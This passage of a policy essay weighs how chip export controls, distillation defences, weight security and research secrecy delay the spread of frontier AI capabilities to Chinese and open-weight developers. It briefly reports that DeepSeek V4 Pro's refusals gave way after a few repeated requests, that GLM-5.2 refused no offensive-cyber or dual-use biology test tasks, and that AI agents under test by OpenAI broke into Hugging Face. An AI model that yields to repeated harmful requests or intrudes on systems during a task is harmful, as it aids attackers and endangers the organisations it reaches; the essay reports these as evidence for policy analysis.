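Whether the delay lasts depends on Chinese hardware. Tom's Hardware lists 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers for Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT and 35 × 10^15 for Nvidia's Rubin, about 17 times as many if both figures use the same number format. The price of computation affects the delay more than the speed of one chip does. If Nvidia's price-performance grew 49% a year and Huawei's grew 25%, the difference would add about a month of delay each year at the tenfold rate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the performance gap to widen at first, but that the move to domestic chips could later make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign controls.

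Washington has also changed its controls often. In January 2026 it stopped presuming denial of licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began considering them case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes. In May it confirmed that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences too, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, so the November rule may face a legal challenge.

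The controls also burden others. Buyers in the five added countries face licensing even if they have no Chinese customers, and Asian data centres have spare capacity. If that capacity caused November's fall in rents, the rule also slightly speeds the spread elsewhere.

### Distillation defences, weights and secrecy

Chan expects defences against distillation to slow development of the models that Chinese companies release between flagships, because those depend more on post-training, while compute limits affect the large pre-training runs. One of Reuters' sources said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to distil. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

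These defences delay the spread only while every strong provider maintains them, so the most weakly defended provider limits what the others achieve. ChinaTalk and Realtid estimate that completely blocking learning from American models might roughly double the gap. The defences also prevent ordinary customers from seeing the exact reasoning behind an answer.

When a developer withholds or postpones its own weights, the spread slows until a rival with a similar model publishes. Meta's choice to keep Muse Spark behind an API lengthened the lag in April, and Moonshot's delays of 11 and 12 days gave testers a little time. Once weights are published, they can't be recalled. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.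 DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply.

When developers withhold weights, users lose the privacy and customisation that downloading allows. AISI notes that users also lose a version that no provider can change or withdraw, and that it needs the weights for part of its own safety research.

Security for closed weights prevents the lag from suddenly falling to zero. A thief who copies a model's files avoids the cost of training, so theft could cancel the delay created by everything else that slows the spread. In January 2025 the US government required export licences for closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes. The government decided in May 2025 not to enforce the framework containing this requirement, and the November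 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights. Protection now depends mostly on developers, who must spend money on it and work more slowly.

Keeping methods secret also raises a follower's costs. Mertens and colleagues estimate that company-specific techniques cut compute needs by a factor of nearly seven, which would put a follower without them about ten months behind if costs fall tenfold a year. Secrecy weakens as staff move and rivals make the same discoveries, and it keeps safety methods from the developers who may need them most. According to *The Closing Window*, research restrictions like those in MIRI's proposed treaty are probably necessary for any restraint that lasts more than a few months. Governments might have to interview researchers regularly about their work, and some researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. The restrictions could slow the yearly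 fall in costs, which no other measure discussed here does directly, but they would also be the most intrusive.

### What the objections change

Controls may push followers to find more efficient methods, which would offset some of the delay. Zhipu says GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model it released on 23 November, matches models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, and if training compute fell in proportion, the saving of about 2.7- to fourfold would cancel five to seven months of delay. Both conditions are doubtful, because the claim is Zhipu's own and parameter counts are a poor guide to compute. Zhipu might also have found the design without controls. The case against controls is stronger when a company publishes such methods, because actors the controls never affected can then use them.

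A cheap system will eventually spread whatever governments do. Nuclear controls required inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out, and they were enforceable partly because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Large clusters of advanced chips are a comparable bottleneck for AI training, but only while a dangerous model still needs them. Complete secrecy plus a further doubling of a follower's costs would raise those costs about 14-fold in total, a delay of about 14 months if training costs fall tenfold a year. That is long enough to repair a great deal of software if people are ready to do it, but too short to develop most new vaccines or rebuild a hospital's computer systems.

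Openness can also help the defenders whom these delays are meant to protect. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The break-in was a single incident at a company full of AI engineers, so it is weak evidence of how a hospital would cope.

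Vetted access gives defenders strong models without making them available to everyone. In October, Anthropic replaced its first limited release with three levels of access to its most capable models. Applicants must qualify, and only organisations can apply for the level that covers authorised test attacks. Anthropic and the US government together vet every member of the least restricted level. A foreign hospital, a volunteer maintainer or an attacker may find it easier to download GLM-5.2 than to qualify.
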